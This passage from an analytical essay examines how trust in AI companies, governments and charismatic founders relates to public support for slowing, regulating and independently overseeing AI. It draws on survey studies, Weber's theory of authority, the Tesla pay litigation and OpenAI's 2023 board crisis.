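| Trust in AI companies | −0.42 | −0.22 | −0.18 | +0.08 (could be chance) |
| Trust in government | +0.36 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.20 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.58 | −0.28 | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Perceived risk from AI | – | +0.76 | – | +0.96 |

How dangerous people think AI is matters more to their support for slowing or banning it than whom they trust. The measure of perceived risk combined four statements, about human extinction and about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. When the regression controls for perceived risk, the link between trust in AI companies and support for slowing AI falls by about half, from 0.27 SD to 0.14 SD, and trust is no longer linked to support for bans.

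The figures fit two explanations of this drop. Trust in the companies may make AI seem less dangerous, and so make a slowdown seem less necessary. In that case, 0.27 is the full effect of trust and 0.14 is the part that doesn't work through fear. Or some people may be relaxed about AI, and so both trust its makers and see no need to slow them down. In that case, 0.27 overstates the effect of trust, and even 0.14 may be too high.

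### Why trust in government appears to point both ways

In the regression, each additional SD of trust in the government was associated with 0.23 SD more support for slowing AI. But the simple correlation was −0.28 when Bullock and colleagues asked directly about trust in governments, and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for the three-question score they used in the main regression. Overall, then, Americans who trusted the government were no more supportive of slowing AI than others, and may have been less supportive.

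Both results can be true because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies. Suppose 200 people answer a survey on slowing AI, with these invented results:

| | Trust the government | Distrust the government |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI companies | 80 people, 45% want a slowdown | 20 people, 35% want a slowdown |
| Distrust AI companies | 20 people, 75% want a slowdown | 80 people, 65% want a slowdown |
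| Everyone | 51% want a slowdown | 59% want a slowdown |

In each of the first two rows, people who trust the government are ten points more likely to want a slowdown. In the bottom row they are eight points less likely to want one, because most of them also trust the companies, and people who trust the companies are less likely to want a slowdown. A regression compares people within each row, while a simple correlation pools everyone together.

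The published correlations are enough to reproduce the reversal. The three-question score for trust in government correlated at 0.50 with trust in companies. If we hold only trust in companies constant, the standard formula for two correlated predictors gives (−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²), or about 0.21, close to the 0.23 in the full regression.

Part of the overlap may come from what Mayer and colleagues called the propensity to trust. A person who trusts most institutions will probably trust both Congress and OpenAI, and worry less about AI in general. The regression removes much of this general trust, leaving trust specific to government. That remaining trust seems to be associated with wanting a slowdown, but the estimate depends heavily on people who trust the government but not the companies, or the reverse.

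The measure also exaggerates the role of trust. Two of the three questions about government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules, which someone can believe without trusting the government. When the researchers used only the direct question about trust, the figure fell from 0.23 SD to 0.09, or 0.14 points. Much of the link therefore seems to come from believing that regulation can work.

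### Support for any regulation at all

Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between support for AI regulation and trust in either technology companies or one's own government. Before their experiment comparing invented rules, they asked respondents in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, and the average answer was 5.28 out of 7. They then compared people with high, middling and low confidence in each, controlling for factors such as country, age, education, income, ideology and perceived risk.

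People with high confidence in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher on support for regulation than people with low confidence. The margin of error runs from about −0.02 to +0.29, so the true difference could be zero. The difference for trust in government was 0.12 points, with a similar margin. In an analysis of only whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, high confidence in the companies did go with more support, with 1.3 times the odds of agreeing. For example, if 70% of people with low confidence agreed, about 75% of people with high confidence would.

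The sample was more than ten times as large as the American one, so its size can't explain the missing link. Suppose people with low confidence in the companies typically answered 2 and people with high confidence answered 6. If the link were as strong as in the American survey, with perceived risk held equal, the trusting group would score about half a point lower. The margin of error rules out a difference that large. Either the link is different in other countries, or it has changed since 2023, or the questions measure different things.

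| | Bullock and colleagues | Lundgren and Tallberg |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,099 adults in the United States | 14,239 adults in seven countries |
| Date | May–July 2023 | December 2025 |
| Trust in companies | Three questions, two of them about the makers of AI | One question on confidence in technology companies |
| Trust in government | Three questions, two of them about its power to regulate AI | One question on confidence in government |
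| Support | Slowing AI, or banning advanced AI | Agreeing that AI requires regulation |

The last row probably explains most of the disagreement. A person who trusts Google may welcome rules on testing and see no reason to slow Google down. She would score high on the question about regulation and low on the questions about a slowdown. She might even want rules because she trusts Google, if she expects it to follow them and worries about its less careful rivals. Enthusiasm for AI also seems compatible with wanting regulation. People who saw AI mainly as an opportunity supported regulation slightly more than people who placed themselves midway between opportunity and risk.

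The way people answer surveys may also have hidden a negative link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation. About 39% of the seven-country sample failed an attention check. Someone who clicks near the top of every scale will appear to both trust the companies and support regulation, which would offset part of any negative link. The American measure of slowdown support is less prone to this problem because one of its three statements was worded in the opposite direction from the other two.

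Trust was related to *who* people wanted to write the rules, however. In the experiment, people with more confidence in technology companies had a weaker preference for government rules over company rules, though they still slightly preferred government rules. People with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for government rules. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons, and they measured trust after the experiment, which may have affected the answers.

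American polling from 2026 also suggests that many people who trust AI companies support outside checks on them. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 24% of respondents had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 9% opposed independent safety standards that would slow development. Even if every opponent trusted the leaders, 15% of respondents would have trusted the leaders without opposing the standards, which is more than three in five of those who trusted them. The true share is almost certainly higher, since some opponents must distrust the leaders.

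### Why neither study shows cause

Both studies compare different people at one moment, so neither can show whether trusting AI companies more would change a person's views on regulation. Those views might shape trust instead. A translator who has lost work to AI may want to slow it down, and then conclude that the companies don't care much about people like her. Something else may also affect both, such as party loyalty or a general liking for new technology. The regressions control for some of these factors, but only those the researchers measured. Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causation, and they call for experiments.

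### Why distrustful societies ask for more rules

Research on other industries suggests that distrust of companies can itself create demand for regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries and found that those with less trust regulate business more heavily. Differences in how much people trusted each other accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally. The paper also estimates that a country where the share of people with no confidence in major companies is ten percentage points higher requires about 16% more steps, after allowing for income, education and population.

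Puzzlingly, people in these countries often distrust the government too. Aghion and colleagues explained this with a model in which some people are honest in business and others harm the public, for instance by polluting. Officials can keep businesses from opening, but dishonest officials let anyone who pays a bribe open one.

A numerical example shows why people might still want regulation when officials are corrupt. Suppose everyone is dishonest, each business is worth between 0 and 1 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and each business that opens does 1.2 of total damage to other people. Without regulation, all the businesses open. They are worth 0.5 on average, so society loses 0.7 per person. With corrupt regulation, officials earn the most by asking for a bribe of 0.5, which only owners whose businesses are worth more than that will pay. Half of the businesses open, and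 these are worth 0.75 on average, so society loses 0.225 per person, which is half of (1.2 − 0.75). The bribes don't add to this loss because they only move money from owners to officials.

In the model, corrupt regulation is therefore bad but much better than none, and a complete ban would be better still, so people want even more control from officials they know to be corrupt. If everyone were honest, the same regulation would only keep useful businesses from opening, and nobody would want it.

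The result depends on how much harm businesses do. By the same arithmetic, if each dishonest business did less than 0.25 of damage, a society would be better off not regulating them, even if it trusted none of them. The case for regulation therefore depends on both distrust and perceived harm, which may partly explain why perceived risk so strongly predicts support for slowing AI.

The survey evidence fits the idea reasonably well. Among tens of thousands of people in rich and formerly communist countries, those with no confidence in major companies wanted the government to take slightly more responsibility, by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Confidence in civil servants made almost no difference. In a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were about eight percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy to a market one, and people who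 distrusted their government were also about three points more likely to prefer a planned economy.

Aghion and colleagues looked at one kind of distrust at a time, so their result should be compared with the simple American correlations, which point the same way. People who trust institutions in general seem to feel less need for rules. Trust in government appears to increase support for slowing AI only when we compare people who trust the companies equally, as the American regression does.

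The theory doesn't fit attitudes to AI neatly, however. Aghion and colleagues counted the English-speaking countries among the more trusting and Latin American and African countries among the less trusting, so their theory would predict more support for regulating AI in Brazil and South Africa than in Britain and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg found the opposite, with average support of 5.28 in Brazil and 5.07 in South Africa, against 5.54 in Britain and 5.40 in the United States. The gaps are small, and people in different countries use rating scales differently. The original correlation between distrust and regulation also disappears among poor countries, so it may hold only in richer ones. The correlation is limited evidence that distrust leads to regulation, since Aghion and colleagues argue that regulation can itself reduce trust.

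### Can companies reduce the demand for rules?

If trust in companies lowers the demand for regulation, companies could reduce that demand by appearing responsible. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this for environmental rules in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on voters, activists and government officials. They asked participants how much they supported strict measures, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme by the companies and asked again.

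In the programmes, companies promised that their plastic containers would have either 30% or 70% recycled content, and either half or all of the companies took part. Even modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined.

In simulations by Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies took no voluntary action. They won in 4% if every company made the 70% promise, and in 16% if every company made only the 30% promise. Companies could therefore get most of the political benefit from a weak promise, as long as they all made it. Malhotra suggests that an industry-wide programme looks more like a real substitute for government rules, and that outside auditors may need to tell the public what companies are actually doing.

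These experiments are better evidence of cause than the AI surveys, because the researchers controlled what people learned about the companies. But they varied the companies' promises rather than trust itself, so respondents may have come to trust the companies more or just decided that the problem was now smaller. Some may also have changed their answers because the programme was the only new information when the question was repeated. Checking whether a company has made an AI model safe is also much harder than measuring the recycled content of a bottle. That could make people more sceptical of AI companies' promises, or less likely to notice a weak one.

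AI companies made a voluntary deal with President Trump just after Quinnipiac's September poll. If people respond to such deals on AI as they did on plastic packaging in the experiments, support for compulsory rules should have fallen since then, provided they believe the whole industry has signed up. One company's reputation for care would probably reduce support less, since its promises don't bind its rivals.

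## How does trust in a person differ from trust in an institution?

People may trust a company because of its rules and staff or because of the person who founded it. If the founder breaks a rule, people who trust the institution will want someone to enforce it, while people who trust the founder may assume that he had a good reason. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) dealt with this difference in his theory of why people obey. Later sociologists asked why people rely on systems run by strangers.

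### Weber's three types of authority

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) distinguished authority from power. Someone has power if he can, for whatever reason, get his way despite resistance. He has authority if people will probably obey his commands and accept his right to give them. People also obey out of habit, affection or self-interest, but Weber thought these motives too unreliable to support a system of rule, even in combination. Every such system therefore tries to make people believe in its right to command. Weber sorted systems of authority by the grounds for that belief.

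| Type | Why people accept it | Whom or what they obey | Limits on commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-rational | Someone enacted the rules properly, and the rules give the official a right to command | The law, and officials only when they act within their office | The powers of the office |
| Traditional | Long-standing customs are sacred | The chief whom custom puts in charge | Custom, with room for the chief's own discretion |
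| Charismatic | The leader has extraordinary qualities | The leader himself | How far followers believe in his gifts |

A tax inspector has legal-rational authority. She can order a shopkeeper to show his accounts but can't give him orders unrelated to tax, and he owes the next inspector the same obedience. Weber put elected presidents in this category too. In the pure form, officials have technical training, don't own their positions and keep the organisation's money separate from their own. He stressed that real cases are rarely pure. An army has ranks and regulations, for example, but soldiers may still be more loyal to one general than another.

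Legal-rational authority depends on trust in institutions, but trust in a person is broader than charismatic authority. A patient may trust her family doctor because he has treated her well for twenty years, without believing he is superhuman or feeling any duty to obey him.

### How a charismatic leader gains and loses authority

"Charisma" comes from early Christianity, where it meant a gift of grace. Weber used it for the quality that makes people treat someone as having supernatural, superhuman or at least exceptional powers. His examples included prophets, war heroes, shamans and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a sophisticated swindler. For Weber's purposes, only the followers' view of the leader mattered, not whether the gift was real.

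A charismatic leader has authority only as long as followers recognise him, but both he and they believe that followers have a duty to recognise a genuine leader. They therefore see a disciple who leaves as a deserter, whereas a voter can switch parties without guilt.

The leader also has to keep proving himself. Originally the proof was a miracle, and later it could be victory or prosperity. If he fails for a long time, and above all if his leadership stops benefiting his followers, his authority will probably disappear. Weber's example was the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after floods, droughts or defeats and sometimes had to abdicate. An official whose department has a bad year, by contrast, can still give orders until someone removes her.

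Weber called charismatic authority "foreign to all rules" and summed up the attitude with a line from the Gospels, "It is written … but I say unto you". The leader's staff are disciples he has called, with no career ladder, fixed salary or defined powers. He settles disputes case by case. A devoted follower therefore sees an inspector who tells the leader what he may do as a lesser person giving orders to a greater one.

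A purely charismatic leader also disdains regular business, though in practice leaders often fell short of this ideal. Such a leader may need a great deal of money for his mission, and he accepts gifts and plunder, but he does not work for a steady income.

### From a leader to an office

This arrangement can't last, because followers want their community to survive and the leader's staff want families, incomes and secure positions. When the leader dies or leaves, they need a successor, who will probably lack his gifts. Weber listed six ways to choose one. The followers can look for a person with certain signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do when seeking a new Dalai Lama, or they can rely on oracles or lots. The old leader can name his successor, or his staff can. The position can pass to a relative, or a ritual can transfer the gift to someone new.

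Each way of replacing a leader changes what people trust. If they choose the new leader by lot, they have to trust the lot. If the position is hereditary, an heir with no charisma can still rule because people recognise his right to the throne. Weber called this change routinization, and it turns a following into an organisation with traditions, offices or both.

Charisma transferred by ritual can become what Weber called the charisma of office. When a bishop ordains a priest, the priest receives sacred powers that don't depend on his character. The power to absolve people of mortal sins, for instance, first belonged to martyrs and ascetics whom Christians admired personally, and later to any bishop or priest. The Donatists, a movement in the early church, rejected the church's view that believers could trust the office regardless of who held it, and argued that unworthy clergy could not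 give valid sacraments.

In his introduction to the English translation of Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), the American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that charisma can survive routinization by passing from the leader to an institution. He also described how authority can move from the office to the person, since officials tend to claim obedience for themselves as individuals and the public often goes along with it. Keeping the two separate takes continual discipline, so an agency that began with clear rules can end up depending on its director's prestige.

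The same tension exists in business. In *Economy and Society*, Weber observed that modern employees owe loyalty to their organisation's impersonal purposes rather than to a master, and that the modern entrepreneur acts as the "first official" of his own firm. By that standard, a company whose staff are loyal to the founder personally is old-fashioned.

### Trusting a system that one cannot check

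People also depend on many organisations that give them no orders. In *Trust and Power* (1979), the sociologist Niklas Luhmann used money as an example of what he called system trust. A person who accepts a banknote assumes that the monetary system works, and she doesn't need to know any banker's motives. She learns this trust easily, because every purchase confirms it. She can't inspect the system herself, so Luhmann argued that she also trusts its internal controls, such as the auditors who check the banks.

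Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist, made a similar argument about technical knowledge in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). People who climb a staircase rely on builders and architects they have never met, whose calculations they couldn't follow. But he added that people meet these systems of expertise through individuals, at what he called access points. Airline passengers know that their safety depends on engineering and air traffic control, but the cabin crew's calm manner still reassures them. One careless doctor can damage a patient's trust in medicine. News reports also affect how much people trust a system.

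Luhmann's account suggests why trust in AI safety is hard to build. People who use a chatbot every day can learn that it is useful, but they learn almost nothing about the risk of a rare disaster, so their experience can't replace inspection. Suppose a careless company has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. The careless company would have a 90% chance of avoiding a serious accident for five years, and the careful one a 99% chance. Someone who initially thought a company was equally likely to be careless or careful should, after five years without an accident, think it only about 52% likely to be careful.

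Few people will ever meet anyone who tests AI models. They encounter an AI company through its product and whoever speaks for it on the news, so a famous chief executive can affect how people see the whole organisation, as Elon Musk seems to with Grok. Anthropic, however, earned a good reputation without a famous chief executive.

### Founders as cult leaders and kings

The political scientist Henry Farrell applied Weber's ideas to Musk in *The Cult of the Founders* (2023). He suggested that Musk was doing badly as head of Twitter, which he had bought in 2022, because he was "a cult leader trying to manage a church hierarchy". Farrell thought Silicon Valley had many such leaders, who hate routine and want to return to the age of charisma. He called this a half-developed theory and said he wasn't completely convinced by it.

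Musk had already run large organisations, which is a problem for the theory. Tesla had nearly 100,000 full-time employees at the end of 2021 and was worth over $1 trillion. A defender could reply that Tesla had grown under Musk, while Twitter's employees had never chosen to follow him. In keeping with this, he asked about 50 Tesla engineers to volunteer to help him judge Twitter's engineering team, much as Weber's leaders sent personal agents instead of officials. But any new owner might bring in people he knows, and Twitter's troubles could have had ordinary causes, such as debt and nervous advertisers.

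For *'Founder as Victim, Founder as God'* (2025), the political theorist Carla Ibled read almost 20 years of books, speeches, interviews and posts by Musk and the investor Peter Thiel to study how they describe founders. Thiel calls new technologies miracles, and Musk compares them to magic that would once have got its maker burned at the stake. Both present their work as a mission to save humanity. Thiel told a class at Stanford that the best arrangement for a start-up was "a king-like founder" who could do more than a democratic ruler. Ibled calls this ideal the entrepreneur-king, after the philosopher-kings whom Plato wanted to govern.

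This self-portrait has the main features of Weber's charismatic type, including the miracle, the mission and the impatience with institutions. Ibled also found a darker side, in which the founder is a victim whom others hate and threaten. Both men dwell on decline and catastrophe, and Thiel also fears ageing and death. Using the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Lacan, she argues that the two sides belong together because nobody can live up to such an image. Weber offers the plainer explanation that a leader who has to keep proving his gifts has good reason to worry about failure.

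Her evidence consists mostly of material that the two men wrote or approved, so it shows what they claim for themselves. It can't show how many people believe them, which matters because, for Weber, the followers' belief decides whether a leader has charismatic authority. She suggests that other technology leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, describe themselves in similar ways, but her study concentrates on two unusually outspoken men.

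### The Tesla pay case

A lawsuit over Musk's pay provides better evidence of how people around a founder treat him, because they had to testify under oath. In 2018, Tesla offered Musk share options worth up to $55.8 billion in 12 instalments, each of which required him to raise Tesla's market value by $50 billion and meet a target for revenue or profit. Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued, and in January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, cancelled the plan. McCormick (2024), in *Tornetta v. Musk*, noted that it was 250 times as large as the median plan at comparable companies.

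Delaware judges normally leave pay decisions to the board. But if someone who controls the company is on the other side of the deal, the defendants have to prove that it was fair. Musk had only 21.9% of the votes, but McCormick found that he controlled this deal, partly because of his standing in the company. She described him as a "Superstar CEO" who was also its chair and founder and had close ties to the directors negotiating with him.

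Testimony showed that Musk and the board's pay committee negotiated little. The head of the committee said of Musk and the board, "We were not on different sides of things." Tesla's top lawyer, who had once been Musk's divorce attorney, carried messages between Musk and the committee. He cried during his deposition out of admiration for Musk. According to McCormick, the board never asked whether it needed the plan to keep Musk. He already owned 21.9% of Tesla, so he would gain about $131 billion if the company's value rose by the planned $600 billion.

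The lawyer's tears seem like a disciple's devotion, but ordinary friendship and self-interest could also explain much of the evidence. One director had done business with Musk for more than 20 years and regularly went on holiday with his family. McCormick wrote only that the board was "perhaps starry eyed". Weber warned that people may fake loyalty for gain, or submit because they see no alternative.

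Musk's treatment of a regulator is closer to the hostility to rules that Weber described. In 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, accused him of fraud over a tweet. To settle the case, he paid $20 million, resigned as Tesla's chair and agreed to get approval for certain statements about the company. At the trial over his pay, he said that he decided which tweets might need review, sent them to a company lawyer, waited as long as he chose, and posted them if the lawyer hadn't commented. Robyn Denholm, his successor as chair, knew this and described it as Musk regulating himself.

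After the ruling, Tesla's shareholders voted again on Musk's pay plan, and 72% supported it, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Shareholder Democracy in Musk Salary Dispute* (2025), a press release from the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that took his side. McCormick refused in December 2024 to change her decision (Reynolds, 2024, *Chancery Rejects Musk's Reasons to Revise Ruling on Tesla Pay Plan*).

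A year later, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay plan in full and awarded Tornetta $1 in damages. The lawyers Bell, Kristy and Grasso, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*, pointed out that the court left many questions unanswered, including what makes someone a controlling shareholder. It ruled only on whether cancelling the plan was the right remedy, and neither upheld nor rejected the finding that Musk had controlled the deal.

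The Washington Legal Foundation called this a victory for shareholder democracy. Weber might have compared the vote to the plebiscites Napoleon used, in which people confirm a leader they already follow. Money is an equally good explanation. Tesla's value had to grow from about $50 billion to $650 billion to meet all the targets, which would have turned $1,000 of shares into roughly $13,000, ignoring any new shares issued. Investors might have voted for Musk out of devotion or gratitude, or because they feared he would leave and the price would fall. A group calling itself Tesla Retail Stockholders (2025) filed a brief supporting the appeal, which suggests commitment, but its members may have had the same mixture of motives.

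### Who follows a founder?

Max Weber located charisma in institutions, rituals and social roles as well as in individuals, according to the political scientist Mauro Barisione in *Reviving meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*. Barisione argues that people misread the concept when they use "charisma" to mean only personal magnetism, such as a particular founder might have. Weber also tied charisma to particular circumstances. A magician gains authority during a drought, and a warlord gains it when enemies attack, because a frightened public expects help from someone in that position.

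"Founder" may now be such a position. Musk was not in charge of Tesla when it began and joined as an investor in 2004, but McCormick wrote that he had earned the title of founder. If the title itself carries prestige, the founder of a new AI company may inherit some of it before proving anything, much as a newly ordained priest does.

Fear of AI might also make people look for saviours. An article in The Conversation argued that charismatic business leaders had made a comeback partly because people were anxious about climate change, war and the economy. It cited the Harvard sociologist Rakesh Khurana, who warned in 2002 that admiration for "saviour" chief executives hides what everyone else contributes. So far, the Slingshot Strategies interviews count against this idea, since people who believed Musk's warning about AI often didn't trust him to manage the danger.

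AI leaders have few devoted followers among the general public. Even Musk's strong admirers are a small minority, and a person can admire a leader without feeling any duty to him. Weber's definition of authority also requires commands. He excluded influence that comes only from a strong market position, so a company doesn't have authority over its customers just because they depend on its product, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day is not obeying Altman by doing so.

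Founders give orders to their staff and need the cooperation of investors and officials. These groups are much smaller than the public but may matter more, because they decide what a company builds, who runs it and which rules it faces. Most of OpenAI's staff, for example, threatened to leave after its board dismissed Altman in 2023. Farrell has also described a following within the industry. *Silicon Valley's thing about Great Men*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, discusses a list of 43 books and websites that Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, thought had shaped Silicon Valley's ideas. The list includes a biography of Musk and books about Theodore Roosevelt and Robert Moses, the official who rebuilt much of New York. Farrell argued that the industry had become preoccupied with greatness and lost some of its earlier modesty.

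Personal prestige can also give a founder influence over government policy, even if few voters admire him, as long as the president does. According to Ibled, Musk's role at the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up to cut spending, let him advise the president directly without Senate confirmation.

Staff and investors often own shares, so they also have financial reasons to support a founder. Following him at a financial loss, for instance by joining his new company for less pay, would be stronger evidence of his charisma. A high share price gives both devoted followers and those who are there for the money a reason to stay. A long slump might separate them, because those who are there for the money would leave first, though Weber would expect even devoted followers to leave eventually.

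Some founders have supported regulation. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that a new government agency should license the most powerful AI models. In 2024, Musk supported a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers. Neither man is a purely charismatic leader, because such a leader would not ask officials to judge his work. But a founder may want rules for his industry and still expect to rule his own company personally, and a licence would also restrain his rivals. Accepting a rule in public also doesn't guarantee that a founder will let others interpret it. Musk agreed to the SEC's conditions and then decided for himself when they applied. A better test of whether a founder accepts legal-rational authority is whether he lets someone he can't dismiss decide what the rules require of him.

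## Does trust in a leader weaken the demand for independent oversight?

There are three plausible answers, and each would produce a different pattern in surveys. Trust may reduce the demand for oversight, because people who are sure that a founder would hold back a dangerous model see little need for inspectors to make him do it. Trust may also lead people to adopt the founder's opinions, so his admirers would want regulation more if he asked for it. Or the demand may come mainly from people who dislike the founders they see on the news, while admiration makes little difference.

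Pollsters can't tell these apart just by comparing people who trust a founder with people who distrust him. The table shows why, using invented figures for the share of people who want outside inspectors to be able to block a founder's models.

| View of the founder | If trust replaces checks | If admirers follow his call for rules | If distrust drives the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust him | 55% | 85% | 70% |
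| No opinion | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Distrust him | 70% | 70% | 85% |

In both the left and right columns, support for inspectors is 15 points lower among people who trust the founder than among people who distrust him. We can only tell whether trust has lowered support or distrust has raised it by comparing both groups with people who have no opinion of him. That comparison is imperfect, because people with no opinion probably follow the news less and may differ in other ways. The middle column also depends on what the founder has said. If he campaigned against inspectors, the people who trust him would presumably turn against them too.

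It also helps to ask people about rival companies. Trust in Sam Altman may be a reason to inspect OpenAI less, but not Google. If his admirers want fewer checks on every company, they are probably just less worried about AI in general.

### What the AI polls rule out

Most Americans appear to want independent oversight of AI whether or not they like Elon Musk. In Verasight's April 2026 poll, 34% had a favourable view of him and 47% an unfavourable one. In its June poll, 89% wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful AI systems. Even if the other 11% all liked Musk, about two thirds of the people who like him would still want the review. And even if everyone who disliked him wanted it, so would about four in five of the remaining Americans.

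These sums combine two polls taken two months apart as if the same people had answered both. Also, almost any sensible safety rule gets about 89% support when respondents give up nothing for it. A question that mentioned a trade-off might reveal bigger differences between admirers and critics.

Personal trust can't have had much effect on national opinion so far, because too few people feel it strongly. If support for oversight were 30 points lower among the 17% of Americans with a very favourable view of Musk than among everyone else, national support would be about five points lower than if the two groups agreed. For Dario Amodei, whom 5% viewed very favourably, the same gap would lower national support by 1.5 points.

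There is little evidence that admirers adopt a leader's call for rules. The Slingshot Strategies interviews provide none, because many people who believed Musk's warning about AI did not trust him. In Verasight's experiment on public ownership of AI companies, naming Bernie Sanders as the sponsor lowered support, mostly among Republicans. If Republicans were a third of the sample, support among everyone else must also have been about two points lower when they saw his name. A difference that small could be chance, but there is no sign that his name made his admirers more supportive of the plan.

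If Musk campaigned for inspections, he might win over some Republicans and put off some of the Democrats who dislike him. A famous advocate is a greater risk for an idea that both parties support than for one that nobody has heard of.

### Presidents and the limits on them

Presidents have far more admirers than AI founders do, so political scientists can study whether people want fewer limits on a leader they like. The comparison is useful because Congress and the courts check the president, who can't dismiss them.

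In *Unilateral powers, public opinion, and the presidency*, Reeves and Rogowski used four nationally representative surveys to study Americans' views of a president's power to make policy without Congress, for instance by executive order. Support for such powers was low and stable over time. People's views varied with whether they approved of the current president, as we would expect if trust replaces checks. But they also varied with how strongly people believed in the rule of law, which suggests that a general belief about how leaders should behave matters as well.

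Reeves and Rogowski, in *No Blank Check* (2022), added surveys and experiments from 2017 to 2020, covering party loyalty, trust in government and cues such as a crisis or opposition from Congress. They also examined the change of president when Trump first took office, which is a good natural test because the person changed while the powers of the office stayed the same. Opinions on presidential power shifted only slightly, according to *When presidential power meets public opinion*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis.

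Opposite movements in the two parties can offset each other in an overall figure, as happened with Pew's figures on AI companies. But the contrast with AI policy is still striking. After Trump returned to office in 2025, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI was 20 points higher than it had been under Biden. People seem to revise their confidence in a government quickly when its leader changes, but they seem to change their views on what leaders should be allowed to do much more slowly. If the same holds for AI, a popular founder could raise trust in his company without much reducing the belief that companies need inspectors.

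A president has his best excuse for acting alone when Congress is deadlocked. *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict*, a related paper, examined whether the public then prefers unilateral action to no change in policy. In the experiments WashU described, Americans overwhelmingly preferred legislation to executive action, and in many cases they preferred no change to one the president made alone. WashU also reported that the researchers found a similar dislike of unilateral power in more than 60 countries in the Americas and Africa.

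People may sound more principled about presidents in general than about the one they voted for. In December 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) asked American voters about Trump by name, and 54% said he was going too far in using the power of the presidency, 37% that he was handling it about right, and 7% that he wasn't going far enough. The same share, 54%, disapproved of the way he was doing his job, while 40% approved. If the same people gave both answers, which the totals alone don't prove, almost none of his supporters thought he was going too far.

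This suggests that someone who admires an AI founder could answer a question about "AI companies" quite differently from a question that names the founder. She might want inspectors for the industry and still think that a particular inspector is harassing the founder.

### Why voters sometimes give checks away

Voters can prefer weaker checks on a leader even when they expect him to abuse his freedom. In *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, Forteza and Pereyra (2017) used a formal model and several Latin American cases to argue that this happens when voters are convinced the checks are blocking necessary reforms.

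Suppose, as a simplified example, that a reform is worth 10 to voters. A legislature that checks the president would block it half the time but would keep him from taking more than 1 for himself, so voters can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4. With no check, the reform is certain but the president takes 4, leaving voters with 6. They are better off without the check, even though they know he will enrich himself. If the legislature blocked only one reform in five, voters could expect 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7, and would keep the check.

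A voter who trusts the president to take only 1 even if nobody stopped him expects to get 9 without the check. She would therefore give up the legislature's check even if it blocked only one reform in five. She loses later if she has misjudged him or if a less honest successor inherits the same freedom.

Venezuelan voters loosened the checks on their president. In December 1999, 72% of those who voted approved a new constitution backed by President Hugo Chávez, and from 2000 he repeatedly obtained the right to rule by decree. Some of those voters probably liked other parts of the constitution, so the result doesn't measure how many wanted a stronger president.

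An AI founder can make the same kind of argument by claiming that safety reviews would delay cures or let China win. People who accept the claim have a reason to oppose reviews whether or not they trust the founder, though trust makes that reason stronger. Most Americans haven't accepted the claim so far, judging by Fox News's December 2025 poll, in which a large majority preferred careful development to a race with China.

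Even if the public dislikes unchecked power, its opinion alone may not restrain a leader. *Checking the American Presidency*, a Law & Liberty review of *No Blank Check*, argues that the separation of powers is what restrains presidents. Its examples are the 22nd Amendment, which limits presidents to two terms, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. A Congress unhappy with Franklin Roosevelt's use of power passed both, but only after he had won four elections and died in 1945. World War II is one reason for the delay, but it is also hard to restrain a leader while voters keep electing him.

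Founders differ from presidents in ways that could raise or lower the demand for checks. Americans learn at school that Congress limits the president, but few learn anything similar about company founders, so belief in the rule of law may do less to protect oversight of AI. But the public can't vote founders out, which is a good reason to want other ways of restraining them.

### When a board takes on a celebrated chief executive

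Staff and investors have more at stake than voters, because their income may depend on a leader the board wants to restrain. Sundberg (2024), in *Altman, Musk, and the dangers of superstar CEOs*, argued that admiration can make such leaders dangerous by convincing them that they are infallible and indispensable. She cited a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Dacher Keltner, who gave one member of each group a brief sense of power and then offered the groups cookies. The powerful members took more than their share and ate messily.

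Findings about cookies may not apply to running an AI company. But if Sundberg is right, trust can make leaders less trustworthy, because they hear fewer objections when everyone trusts them. Her remedy is for leaders to invite challenge. She noted that an ordinary employee came up with the idea for Amazon Prime, and that colleagues had to talk Steve Jobs into entering the mobile phone market. But she chose these examples from successful companies, and in each the leader decided to listen. Leaders can stop listening, so a board also needs the power to dismiss them.

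OpenAI's board used that power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, so the board did not answer to investors. Altman also could not dismiss the board, so on paper it was close to an independent overseer.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and as Sundberg noted, the main investor, Microsoft, also preferred Altman to an OpenAI without him. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had the legal power it needed, but it could not run an AI company without the engineers and Microsoft's money, and it could lose both.

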